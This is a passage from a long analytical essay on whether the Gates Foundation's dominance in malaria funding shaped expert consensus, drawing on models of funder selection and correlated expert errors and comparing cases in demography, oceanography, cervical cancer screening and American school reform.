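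Other scientists criticised IHME openly. Colin Mathers, who had managed health statistics at WHO, said he stopped advising IHME because its director, Christopher Murray, would not share basic information about its methods. Peter Byass, a professor of global health in Sweden, said nobody could replicate its estimates. IHME replied that it published uncertainty ranges, that other estimates existed for nearly everything it measured, and that it welcomed criticism. One researcher asked The Nation for anonymity because he was afraid of provoking Murray, not of losing Gates money.

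Competition between IHME and WHO later weakened. *Global health disruptors* (Tichenor and Sridhar, 2018) reports that the two organizations agreed in May 2018 to publish a single study of the world's burden of disease from 2019. WHO also agreed to use IHME's data in its planning. Tichenor and Sridhar saw advantages in this, because IHME had more resources and the two organizations would have to settle their differences over method. But they worried about relying on one partnership whose methods even experts struggled to follow. A later account from the Geneva Graduate Institute describes IHME as dominant and WHO as increasingly reliant on its numbers.

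WHO still publishes its own malaria estimates, which can be compared with IHME's, but the difference in resources between the two is likely to grow. *Gates Foundation's $540 million gift to science comes as the federal government* (Lake, 2026) reports a new ten-year grant that will let IHME expand its main study from about 925 locations to nearly 5,000. In 2012, when WHO was the established authority, IHME gave the field a second set of estimates. It is less useful as a check on the foundation, which has paid for most of its rise.

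### The grantees' letter

Soon after McCoy's study appeared in 2009, several scientists defended how the foundation gave out money in a letter to The Lancet, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*. They disclosed in the letter that they had received major Gates awards for malaria programmes.

They objected that the study had missed indirect recipients, and cited their own grants as evidence. Six of their programmes had European or American institutions as the main recipients but passed most of the money on to developing countries. They also denied that the foundation chose projects through personal networks without independent review. They had found its review process rigorous, and said that close contact with project officers had helped them without making the process less rigorous.

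The letter fairly corrected the study on indirect recipients, since the scientists who signed it knew where their own money had gone. Their six programmes show that the study's method could badly mislead, though not where the rest of the foundation's money went. The letter's point about review is weaker because the signatories had all won large grants. An applicant who lost to someone with better connections would have had a different experience and no reason to sign.

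A loyal grantee trying to please the foundation would write such a letter, but so would a grantee who had read an unfair article about a programme they knew well, and both would include the same disclosure and the same facts. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about the motive from the letter. Kochi's theory predicts that linked scientists will defend one another's funding, but people also ordinarily correct mistakes about their own work.

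A letter from Gates grantees who agreed with McCoy would have been far more revealing, because loyalty to the foundation could not explain it. If no grantees wrote one, that would be weak evidence that they were afraid to, since satisfied grantees would not have written one either.

### Surveys of grantees

In 2010 the foundation published results from a confidential survey of its grantees by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a non-profit that runs similar surveys for many foundations. Grantees thought well of the foundation's effect on their fields but rated it below most other funders for clear communication and responsiveness. They were evidently willing to complain anonymously. The foundation deserves credit for making the results public.

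The survey covered how the foundation treats the people it funds, which doesn't show whether they agree with it or feel free to disagree. A scientist could like the foundation's staff and still be afraid to contradict them. The survey also left out people who never applied because they expected a refusal. There seems to be no survey of whether malaria scientists have withheld criticism to protect their funding.

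### How to tell fear from agreement

Asking scientists directly would probably produce too few admissions, because someone who is afraid of a funder may also be afraid to admit it in a survey. Survey researchers sometimes address this problem with a list experiment. They randomly split respondents into two groups and give the first group four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a grant proposal this year". The second group gets the same four and a fifth, "I have withheld a criticism because it might upset a funder". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, so nobody can tell who admitted to the fifth.

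share who withheld criticism = average count in the second group − average count in the first

If the averages were 2.1 and 1.8, about 30 percent of respondents would have withheld a criticism. With 884 respondents, as in Brew and colleagues' eradication survey, the margin of error would be roughly 13 percentage points, assuming that answers typically differ from the average by about one statement.

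To learn whether the Gates Foundation was responsible, researchers would have to compare scientists it funded with scientists it did not. Suppose 30 percent of the funded scientists and 10 percent of the others had held back from disagreeing. If the two groups were the same size, reliably detecting that difference would take about 3,100 respondents. That is about 40 percent of the people Brew and colleagues invited, but only 11 percent of the people invited took part.

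Journals may already hold better evidence in their peer reviews, which are usually anonymous, because many reviewers also comment on the same research in public. If Gates-funded scientists were as tough as others in anonymous reviews of Gates-funded trials but milder under their own names, fear would be the most likely explanation. If they were equally mild in both, they probably believed what they said, although their funding could still have influenced their beliefs.

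Researchers could also follow the same scientists after their Gates grants ended. Those who had been afraid to disagree should become more critical once they have less to lose, while those who agreed should mostly go on agreeing. The former Gavi staff who spoke to Storeng fit the first description, but some had left after losing an argument and had other reasons to be bitter, so scientists who retired on schedule would make a fairer test.

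## How can one funder shape a consensus without anyone being dishonest?

A funder can change what a field agrees on even if every scientist in it says what they believe. It can do so by choosing whom to pay, exposing experts to the same sources of error, narrowing the range of approaches they try, or leaving too few outsiders to review their work. Philosophers and statisticians have built simple models of most of these processes, and the models show that honest people can reach a consensus shaped by a funder. Finding out whether this happened in malaria research requires checking the record for the evidence each process would leave.

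### Choosing whom to pay

Suppose 100 scientists belong to two equal camps that use different methods, and a funder prefers one of them. The funded camp grows by 20 percent a round as it hires and trains people, and the other shrinks by 10 percent as its members retire or leave. After five rounds:

- funded camp: 50 × 1.2⁵ = about 124 scientists
- other camp: 50 × 0.9⁵ = about 30 scientists

The field has gone from an even split to a split of 81 percent to 19 percent, though nobody has changed their mind. This is a selection effect, in which a field's average opinion changes because of who receives money and stays.

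*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) argues that something similar happened in heart medicine. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to try to prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and others judged them by whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks to measure instead of years. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker test. Those researchers published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on the US drug regulator's advisory panels. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

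Morganroth favoured the quick test both before and after working with the companies. Many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, so they do not look corrupt. Robert Winkle, another early enthusiast, lost his company contracts after he noticed deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. The companies may simply have been choosing whom to pay, but colleagues who heard that he had lost his contracts would also have had a reason to keep quiet, so selection and self-censorship can be hard to separate.

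Holman and Bruner then simulated a community in which money could not affect anyone's reasoning. Twenty scientists choose between two treatments, one of which works 50 percent of the time and the other 45. In each round they test the treatment they think is better, share their results and update their beliefs. Some of their methods make the worse treatment look better than it is, and a company pays the scientists who use those methods to run more trials. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer learns the methods of an existing scientist, most often a productive one. Even small amounts of company money made the community much less likely to settle on the better treatment.

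Adding a public funder helped only if that funder ignored company-funded work when it judged applicants. When the public funder rewarded productive scientists, it gave more money to people whom the company had already made productive, and the bias got worse. Malaria scientists could apply to the NIH as well as to the Gates Foundation, but if the NIH judged them by their Gates-funded publications, it may have reinforced the foundation's choices.

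One objection to the model is that it assumes the company knows in advance whose methods will favour its product. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) built a version with 100 scientists in which the company has to learn this from their results. The company could still stop the community from reaching the truth, and more easily when the scientists' methods were more varied. This fits the finding that even well-designed company-funded trials tend to favour their sponsors.

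The link between money and influence may be looser than the model requires. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) cites a study which found that most of Britain's most influential health scientists had no funding from the country's top three public and charitable funders. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), which uses related models to explain why scientists avoid risky research, notes that such models show how something could happen but don't show that it did.

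A drug company can profit from a useless drug if doctors believe it works. The Gates Foundation gains nothing from a malaria drug that fails, so it has less reason to prefer study methods that make a drug look better than it is. But it might still prefer scientists who share its hopes for vaccines or eradication.

If selection explains the consensus, scientists will hold their views before they receive their grants. A survey that followed the same scientists for years would find little change in their opinions, even if opinion across the field changed a lot. The IPTi trials don't fit selection for methods likely to produce favourable results, because the Gates-funded trials found slightly less protection than later trials without Gates money. Selection for people who favoured eradication is more plausible, since the foundation announced that goal publicly. One could test this by comparing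 what grantees and other scientists wrote about eradication before 2007.

### Sharing the same errors

A health minister who hears twenty malaria experts agree will probably feel more confident than one who hears only three. How much more confident the minister should be depends on whether the experts tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this with the correlation between two experts' errors, r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The number of independent experts who would be equally informative is:

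effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If each expert's estimate has an error variance of v (a measure of how far it typically is from the truth), the average of m independent experts has an error variance of v/m, and the average of n correlated experts has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The formula comes from setting these two variances equal and solving for m.

For twenty experts with r = 0.3, the effective number of independent experts is 20 ÷ 6.7, or about three. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

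The formula applies when the experts are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. Those conditions poorly describe malaria research in 2008, when the foundation supplied about a third of the money. Suppose that seven of the twenty experts are grantees whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, and the other thirteen are independent of everyone. The average of all twenty is then as accurate as the average of about 12 independent experts, instead of three. Twelve is too high, because scientists with different funders still read the same papers, but the example shows how much experts outside the foundation's funding can help.

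The same problem arises with votes. The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 says that when a group chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and each member is more likely to be right than wrong and errs independently, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time in a group of three and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

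Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, studies what happens when voters sometimes copy an opinion leader, a role that a funder could play. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two votes is the square of the probability that a voter copies. Putting those correlations into the formula gives a rough idea of the damage:

| How often each expert copies the leader | Correlation | What twenty experts are worth |
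|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.01 | about 17 |
| 30% | 0.09 | about 7 |
| 55% | 0.30 | about 3 |
| 70% | 0.49 | about 2 |

A correlation of 0.3 is therefore a strong assumption if the funder is its only cause, because each expert would have to adopt the funder's view more than half the time. A funder that swayed experts one time in ten would do little harm.

Karge also gives a limit on how much copying a large group can tolerate. Suppose that experts judging independently would favour the right answer by 65 to 35, a margin of 0.3. The majority of a large enough group will still almost always be right if each expert copies the leader less than 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or about 23 percent, of the time. Above that limit, the majority of a large group follows the leader, so it is right only as often as the leader is.

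*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured error correlations among AI models, which are easier to test than scientists. Nine models from seven companies answered 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, making the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Models from different companies can therefore share mistakes, and scientists with different funders could likewise share errors they picked up from the same training or the same influential paper.

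Agreement alone is not evidence of correlated errors, because experts also agree on things that are true, such as that mosquitoes spread malaria. Correlated errors show up only on questions that some experts get wrong. If the funder is responsible, its grantees will tend to get the same questions wrong in the same direction, more than scientists with other funders do. Researchers could check this by scoring old forecasts, such as predictions of a vaccine's efficacy. The early excitement about IPTi looks like a shared error, but it came from a single trial that WHO's research programme had funded and that people inside and outside the Consortium had read.

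### Giving up on alternatives too early

Scientists can do worse as a group if they all pursue the most promising idea than if some pursue a less promising one. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens studied how a field should divide its labour between such ideas.

Suppose ten teams want to make a malaria vaccine. There are two approaches, A and B, and only one can work. The odds are 60 to 40 in favour of A, and a team on the right approach has a 20 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one team succeeds is:

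- all ten teams on A: 0.6 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 54 percent
- six on A and four on B: 0.6 × (1 − 0.8⁶) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8⁴) = 68 percent

Kitcher argued that the desire for credit can produce a split like this without anyone planning it. If all ten teams work on A and only one gets the credit for a success, each has about a 5 percent chance of getting it. A team that switches to B has no competitors, so its chance of getting the credit is 8 percent. Holman and Bruner quote Kitcher as saying that science can make "good epistemic use of the grubbiest motives". Strevens made a related argument about the custom of rewarding only the first to make a discovery.

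A dominant funder that pays only for A removes this incentive, because a team can't pursue credit on B without money. The funder could instead pay for the best split, but then the whole field would rely on one organisation's estimate of the odds. The foundation may have improved the split in malaria research by backing transmission-blocking vaccines, which companies had little reason to develop.

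A field can also drop a good idea through bad luck. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulated scientists who each test the option they favour and learn from their colleagues' results. In some conditions the community was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's work.

A simplified example shows why. A new drug cures 55 percent of patients and the old one 50. Five teams each try the new drug on 20 patients and drop it if fewer than half recover. If each team looks only at its own results, the chance that all five drop the drug is about one in 1,000. If they pool their results and apply the same rule to the total, the chance is about 13 percent. If all five drop it, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. But each separate team has a 25 percent chance of wrongly dropping the drug, and a team that does will take longer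 to learn that the new drug is better. Zollman found a similar trade-off between reliability and speed.

Later work weakened this conclusion considerably. *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) found that the benefit of less communication disappears under many settings of the model, and called reducing contact between scientists "a robustly poor recommendation". According to a summary quoted in *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020), the benefit matters only for hard problems. In the example above, testing the drug on 100 patients per team instead of 20 would reduce the chance that the pooled results mislead everyone to about 1 percent.

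Criticism of the IPTi Consortium should therefore focus on its standard dosing schedule, not on its decision to let teams share results. Trials that followed the schedule could not detect reactions to later doses.

If a funder has narrowed a field, scientists will abandon approaches after little testing, and the people who revive them will tend to come from outside the funder's network. Another test is to count the kinds of product under development before and after the funder arrived. In malaria research that number probably rose, because the foundation paid for drugs, vaccines and insecticides when many companies had lost interest.

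### Reviewing one another's work

Kochi said independent reviewers were becoming hard to find because so many scientists had linked grants. Reviewers are useful because they may notice what the researchers missed, which is less likely if both have the same blind spots.

Suppose a team fails to notice a serious flaw in its study 20 percent of the time, and so does a reviewer. If their oversights are independent, both miss the flaw 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. If their oversights have a correlation of 0.3, the figure rises to 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8.8 percent. If the reviewer shares all the team's blind spots, it is 20 percent, the same as with no review. A policy committee that checked the study again would cut the 4 percent to under 1 if its oversights were also independent, but would leave the 20 percent unchanged if it shared the same blind spots. In either case, an outsider would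 think the study had passed three checks.

The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the correlation. A reviewer may have learned the same methods as the researchers, or may give a colleague the benefit of the doubt because a failed trial would hurt them both. Kochi worried about that shared interest. It can influence reviewers without their knowing it, but a reviewer who sees a flaw and says nothing is being dishonest, so part of Kochi's complaint goes beyond innocent error.

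In the heart-drug case, the manufacturers organised a conference on how the regulator should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Researchers with other views attended but did not give the presentations on how to measure whether the drugs worked. The IPTi dispute was similar in some ways. The Gates Foundation paid for trials, for the office inside WHO that prepared the evidence, and for the Institute of Medicine's review. Even so, WHO's expert group withheld its approval in 2007, and the Institute of Medicine asked for an independent audit of the Consortium's analysis.

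If shared reviewers are a problem, grantees should rate one another's work more highly than outsiders rate it. A journal or grant agency could test this by sending the same papers or proposals to both groups. Outsiders should also find more than their share of the flaws discovered later. The reports of skin reactions from the German-funded trials fit this prediction, but the difference in dosing schedules could explain them just as well.

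### How a dominant funder can help

Each of these processes can also bring a field closer to the truth. The company in Holman and Bruner's model does harm because it backs the worse treatment. If the funded camp in the two-camp example had the better method, 81 percent of the field would be using it after five rounds, perhaps sooner than argument alone would have persuaded that many researchers.

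Following a well-informed funder can also make a small field more accurate. If each expert is right 60 percent of the time and the funder 80 percent, a majority vote of three independent experts would be right 65 percent of the time, so they would do better to adopt the funder's view. A majority vote of 101 such experts would be right 98 percent of the time, so adopting the funder's view would lower their accuracy to 80 percent. Malaria research was a small, neglected field when the foundation arrived and a much larger one by 2008, so deference that was once useful may have become harmful. This assumes that the foundation was better informed than the scientists, which nobody has measured.

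Complete independence would not be ideal either. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are in basic tension. Experts become competent partly by studying the same evidence and learning from one another, which makes their errors more alike. Going along with colleagues can also be a sensible way to use data that others collected, a point that *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) attributes to Zollman.

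The foundation's best defence is probably that many of the experts would not have been there without its money. Twenty experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as three independent experts, which is still more than two independent experts would provide. The new experts can also run trials and collect data, which the formula ignores because it takes each person's accuracy as fixed. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) counts a crowd as wise if its combined judgement has a smaller expected squared error than that of a randomly chosen member. When every member is equally likely to be chosen, a simple average always meets this standard unless all the members make identical errors. But this is a low standard for a health ministry deciding whether to give a drug to healthy babies.

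Scientists may also agree because the evidence is good, as WHO's experts probably did about the seasonal treatment, SMC. When evidence produces a consensus, agreement should come after the results and include people with no connection to the funder.

### When does agreement deserve trust?

People who cannot judge the trials for themselves need some other way to decide how much an expert consensus is worth. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that a consensus is good evidence when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it, and gives three conditions:

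- **Social calibration.** The people who agree use the same standards of evidence and share enough basic concepts to be agreeing about the same thing.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Different kinds of evidence seem to point the same way, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence that doesn't.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in their backgrounds, interests and sources of money.

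A consensus can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Miller explains the need for social diversity with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Studies of patients and of smoke chemistry both support it, and they share no obvious flaw. Then it emerges that tobacco companies backed all the studies, directly or indirectly. Knowledge is no longer the best explanation for the agreement, even though the studies themselves have not changed.

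Large groups that divide the work and criticise one another usually do better than individuals, so Miller does not ask scientists to work in isolation. But a consensus can be wrong even when the interests behind it are varied. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, when the usual cause was a bacterium. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. These separate influences all favoured the same mistake, though no single funder directed them.

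A consensus that fails Miller's conditions may still be correct, but the agreement adds nothing to the case for the claim, so one has to look at the evidence itself.

In 2007, for example, most of the IPTi trial teams belonged to one Gates-funded consortium, WHO's standard of proof was unclear, and worrying safety reports had just arrived. An outsider would have been right to give the teams' agreement little weight, even though the treatment was probably safe and did prevent some malaria. SMC meets the condition on evidence much better because its trial results are large and consistent. It is harder to say how well it meets the condition on diversity, since the foundation paid for many of those trials too.

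Miller's conditions apply less easily to eradication. The field's agreement that eradication is desirable rests partly on values, which trials cannot settle. The Lancet Commission's prediction that the world can eradicate malaria by 2050 is a factual claim, but it never became a consensus.

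## Do other fields with a dominant funder show the same pattern?

Researchers in several other fields have made complaints similar to Kochi's. In demography, oceanography, cervical cancer screening and American school reform, large funders influenced what people studied or tried. The evidence that they changed what researchers concluded is weaker. Funding's effect on conclusions has been measured best for drug companies, which profit when a trial goes well. Alzheimer's researchers have faced accusations of enforcing an orthodoxy, although their field has no dominant private donor.

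### Demography and family planning

In the United States, private donors largely built demography, the study of births, deaths and migration. Merchant's *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World* begins with Edward Scripps, a newspaper owner who blamed overpopulation for the poverty he saw in Asia and created the country's first population research centre in 1922. From 1928 the main sponsor was the Milbank Memorial Fund, a public health charity that hoped to show that birth control reduced poverty. It paid to set up the field's professional association, its first journal and its first graduate programme. After the Second World War the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations and the Population Council, a non-profit in New York, became the main sponsors. Their shares of the field's money are unclear. A concentration index would also count them as separate funders, even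 though they all wanted slower population growth.

In 1988 Paul Demeny charged in *Population and Development Review* that demographers had grown too close to the agencies and foundations that supported family planning. According to *The Social Construction of Population Science* (Greenhalgh 1996), Demeny argued that they had become preoccupied with the practical side of family planning programmes and had neglected what people wanted and the social and economic conditions that shaped those wishes.

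That gap matters because there are two common explanations for large families. Parents may want many children, or they may want fewer but lack contraceptives. Handing out contraceptives reduces family size much more in the second case. If funders pay mainly for research on how to deliver contraceptives, the field will learn a lot about delivery but little about which explanation is right. Funders' influence over what gets studied can then shape what the field concludes, because researchers test only one of the explanations.

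Demeny was an insider. According to the Population Council's obituary, he joined the Council as a vice president in 1973, founded the journal two years later and retired in 2012. The complaint evidently did not end his career, though a junior researcher without a journal would have taken a bigger risk by making it.

Greenhalgh replied that Demeny and other critics had made demographers look unprincipled without comparing them with anyone else. In her account, demography developed too late to get its own university departments, so its researchers lacked secure funding. Most of the demand for their work came from governments and, to a lesser extent, foundations, which wanted help with policies they had already chosen. Two leaders of the field, Philip Hauser and Otis Dudley Duncan, had admitted in 1959 that much of this demand was "of an extra-scientific character". Greenhalgh's explanation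 is kinder than Demeny's, but she conceded much of his charge, writing that demographers sometimes had to defend theories because their sponsors found them useful, even when the theories fitted the evidence badly.

Historians disagree about how far the funders changed demographers' minds. Hodgson, in *Demography as social science*, says the field turned from explaining birth rates to trying to lower them between the mid-1940s and the mid-1950s. He traces this change to demographers' own theory, which seemed to predict that population would outgrow the economy in poor countries. Merchant argues that the idea of overpopulation came from businessmen, philanthropists and diplomats, and that demographic research never gave population control more than "ambivalent support". If Merchant is right, the funders mostly changed what outsiders believed demographers had found. A donor can get much of the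 benefit of a consensus by publicising the research it likes, even while researchers remain unsure.

By the 1990s, family planning research made up a small share of what the field's leading journals published. Greenhalgh counted 642 articles and notes in three of them from 1988 to 1994. About 44 percent dealt with reproduction, but only 15 percent of those, or about 7 percent of the total, were about contraception, fertility policy or family planning programmes. The count excludes the many specialist family planning journals, and one of the three journals was Demeny's own.

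The theories changed less. Greenhalgh found that nearly all explanations of falling birth rates still assumed that poor countries would follow the West's path, an idea that most other social scientists had dropped two decades earlier. Policy changed more visibly in 1994, when governments at a United Nations conference in Cairo put reproductive health and women's rights ahead of population targets, after years of campaigning by women's groups. Some funders had already moved on to child health and the environment. Since funding, politics and research all changed within a few years, it is hard to tell whether Demeny's criticism made any difference.

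### Oceanography under the US Navy

American oceanography came much closer to having a single funder. The field was small and poor before the Second World War, and afterward the Navy's Office of Naval Research was its sole patron for several decades, according to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of Naomi Oreskes's history *Science on a Mission* (2021). "Sole" slightly overstates the Navy's role, since the National Science Foundation was paying for deep-sea drilling by the late 1960s. But the field's Herfindahl index was probably still far above the 0.18 of malaria research in 2008.

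The Navy wanted to detect Soviet submarines and protect its own, so it paid for research on how sound travels underwater. Sonar works badly near the thermocline, a layer where temperature changes quickly with depth. Almost everyone had ignored that layer. In their review of *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge describe how the Navy's interest in it led to an important model of how deep water circulates.

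The Navy's influence on equipment also accidentally helped science. The Navy built Alvin, a small deep-diving submarine, to study the sea floor for military purposes and to help salvage sunken submarines. For the first three years, oceanographers could not use it for basic research and showed little interest in doing so. They later used it to discover hot springs on the ocean floor, where animals live on chemical energy instead of sunlight.

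Marine biology suffered because the Navy had little use for it. Japanese scientists took the first underwater photographs of a live giant squid only in 2004, and Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* suggests that this could have happened much sooner. Researchers also had little reason to study how naval technology harmed sea life. That was convenient for the Navy, but Oreskes does not accuse it of malice.

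Secrecy had a more direct effect on conclusions. The Navy classified much of the data on the ocean floor, and only US citizens could get clearance to see it. Some oceanographers got around the rules by publishing blurred maps. Watkins and Ohnesorge report that the secrecy delayed acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates, because scientists could not discuss the relevant data openly. The delay did not require anyone to lie or keep quiet about an opinion. Nothing comparable happened in the IPTi dispute, since the Consortium's members published their disappointing results.

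One administrator at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts came closer to bending his conclusions for money. He promoted burying nuclear waste in the seabed, which would have kept his research programme relevant, and disputed or ignored evidence that movements of the sea floor made this risky. Other scientists at Woods Hole objected that the Navy, their patron, had too much influence over the institution's priorities, in an episode known as the Palace Revolt.

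Navy funding fell sharply at the end of the Cold War, and the gaps it had left in research became a problem for oceanographers. They proposed to measure global warming by sending loud pulses of sound through the ocean, since sound travels faster in warmer water. Marine biologists and members of the public objected that the noise might hurt whales and other marine mammals. The oceanographers had not expected this objection and had little evidence to address it, because they had had little contact with marine biologists for decades.

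Oreskes also argues that Navy funding made oceanographers slow to recognise climate change. This is harder to establish, because without the Navy there would have been far fewer oceanographers who could have recognised it.

Oreskes's interviews suggest that scientists can be unreliable sources on how funders influenced them. She found that oceanographers often later played down the military purposes that had guided their research. This was more common than pretending that their work had military value to get Navy money, which they jokingly called painting their projects blue. Some who played down these purposes may have believed their own accounts. The people at WHO and the foundation who denied that pressure had affected the IPTi decision could also have been mistaken, even if they believed what they said.

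### Cervical cancer screening

Two American pathologists, Eric Suba and Stephen Raab, quoted Kochi's memo in 2011 and wrote that "similar warnings appear appropriate" for efforts to prevent cervical cancer. They were criticizing the Alliance for Cervical Cancer Prevention, which the Gates Foundation had set up in 1999 with a $50 million grant. The foundation's share of all research on cervical cancer prevention is unclear.

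The dispute was about how to screen women in poor countries for cervical cancer. In a Pap smear, a laboratory worker examines cells from the cervix under a microscope. Newer tests look for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. In *Lessons Learned From Successful Papanicolaou Cytology Cervical Cancer Prevention*, Suba and Raab accused the alliance of assuming from the start that poor countries needed something other than Pap smears, and then designing studies that favoured the alternatives. In several of these studies, local laboratories read the Pap smears while American or European laboratories ran the HPV tests, so any difference in results could have come from the laboratories instead of the tests. This is a serious criticism, and readers can check it against the published methods.

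Suba and Raab's argument about the alliance's large trial in India is weaker. Indian laboratories ran both tests, and the Pap smear found as many precancerous lesions as the HPV test, with fewer false alarms. Yet significantly fewer women died of cervical cancer in the HPV group. Suba and Raab concluded that the difference must have come from follow-up care or from differences between the groups. But they also point out that only a quarter to a half of the most severe precancerous lesions become cancer, so two tests could find equal numbers of lesions while one found more of those that would become cancer.

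Suba and Raab had a large stake in the answer. They had spent years promoting Pap smears in Vietnam through a volunteer charity that took in about $10,000 a year. The foundation turned down the charity's requests for meetings in 1999 and 2002. In 2006 the charity asked for a grant to improve Pap screening, and the foundation replied that it would consider such a project only for HPV screening. Their paper compares the Vietnamese Pap programme with the foundation and its alliance, and presents the programme as the success. A rejected applicant can still be right, and may know the weak points of a rival method better than anyone. But advocates of the Pap smear could also protect work they depend on, as Kochi worried scientists do.

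Their main evidence for the Pap smear was that cervical cancer rates in Ho Chi Minh City fell by 45 percent between 1998 and 2003, after screening began. They acknowledged that data for three of those years were missing and that organised screening had probably reached too few women to explain the whole fall.

Later evidence has mostly favoured the newer methods. In 2021 WHO recommended HPV testing over Pap smears as the first choice for screening. Suba and Raab had also warned that HPV vaccines might never prevent cancer, but researchers using national records in Sweden and England have since found far less cervical cancer among women vaccinated as girls. These results seem to support the foundation's investment in new technology, but they don't answer Suba and Raab's main complaint, that women went unscreened while researchers worked on something better. In 2011 the standard HPV test cost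 $20 to $30, too much for most poor countries.

### American schools

The Gates Foundation paid for a tiny share of American education. Jay Greene, a critic of its education work, wrote in Education Next's *Gates Foundation Follies (Part 1)* that all private giving came to less than a third of one percent of what public schools spent. He argued that donors could have a real effect only by changing how governments spent their much larger budgets.

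The foundation first spent more than $2 billion over nine years trying to improve high schools directly, partly by making them smaller. Gates admitted in *2009 Annual Letter from Bill Gates* that many of the small schools "did not improve students' achievement in any significant way". New schools had done better than existing ones that tried to change. The foundation had stopped funding small schools in 2008 because too few of their graduates were ready for college, according to Chalkbeat, an education news site.

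The Gates Foundation may have given up on small high schools too early, at least in New York, where it had spent $150 million. Many small schools there used lotteries when they had more applicants than places, so researchers could compare similar students who had won and lost. MDRC's *Long-Term Findings Show New York City’s Small High Schools Boost Postsecondary Enrollment* (2026) covers 16,000 students who started high school between 2005 and 2008. The small schools raised the share who went straight on to further education by 9.5 percentage points and the share who earned a four-year degree by 2.5 points. They had no effect on employment or earnings six years after the students were due to finish high school.

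The foundation paid for that research too, which is normally a reason to be a little wary of a finding that the programme worked. But a lottery leaves less room for bias than most designs, and the foundation had publicly called much of the programme a disappointment long before 2026.

The foundation's next large project was teacher evaluation. From 2009 to 2016, three school districts and four charter school organisations rated teachers by observing lessons and measuring their students' progress. They used the ratings in decisions about hiring, training, pay and dismissal. The project cost $597 million, of which the foundation supplied $237 million, about 40 percent. The foundation also asked the RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research to find out whether the project worked.

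*Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018) found that students in the project did little better than those at similar schools outside it. The same team's summary, *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* (2019), reports gains in high school English at some sites and losses in mathematics for younger pupils at the charter schools. By the end, most sites rated only 1 or 2 percent of their teachers ineffective, so the ratings did little to identify bad teaching.

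RAND's summary says plainly that the project failed to meet its goals for students. Education Next's *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes* still criticizes the summary as too gentle, because the full report's results were generally "null to negative". The foundation paid for an evaluation that could embarrass it, and the researchers published the unfavorable result. This is good evidence that the funding did not sway these evaluators' conclusions.

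The foundation had already affected policy by then. Frederick Hess of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told Education Week (2013) that the foundation had "profoundly shifted the direction of the policy debate" on teacher quality. Three of the four states in the project introduced their own teacher evaluation rules while it was running. Some sites kept parts of the system after the disappointing results because state law now required them.

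These state rules also made the evaluation harder to interpret because many comparison schools were rating teachers in similar ways. Stecher and colleagues could therefore measure only what the foundation's version added. If a funder persuades everyone to adopt its idea before the results are in, no group without it is left for comparison. WHO avoided a similar problem with IPTi by waiting for results.

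Hess also gave one of the most direct admissions of self-censorship in any of these cases. The Cato Institute, another free-market think tank, quotes him as saying that researchers show "an exquisite carefulness" about anything that could reflect badly on a foundation. "We're all implicated," he added. He later objected that the New York Times had made this sound like a remark about the Gates Foundation, when he meant foundations in general. His institute had received $3.7 million from the Gates Foundation since 2008, so he was describing his own situation.

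### Alzheimer's research: an orthodoxy without a private patron

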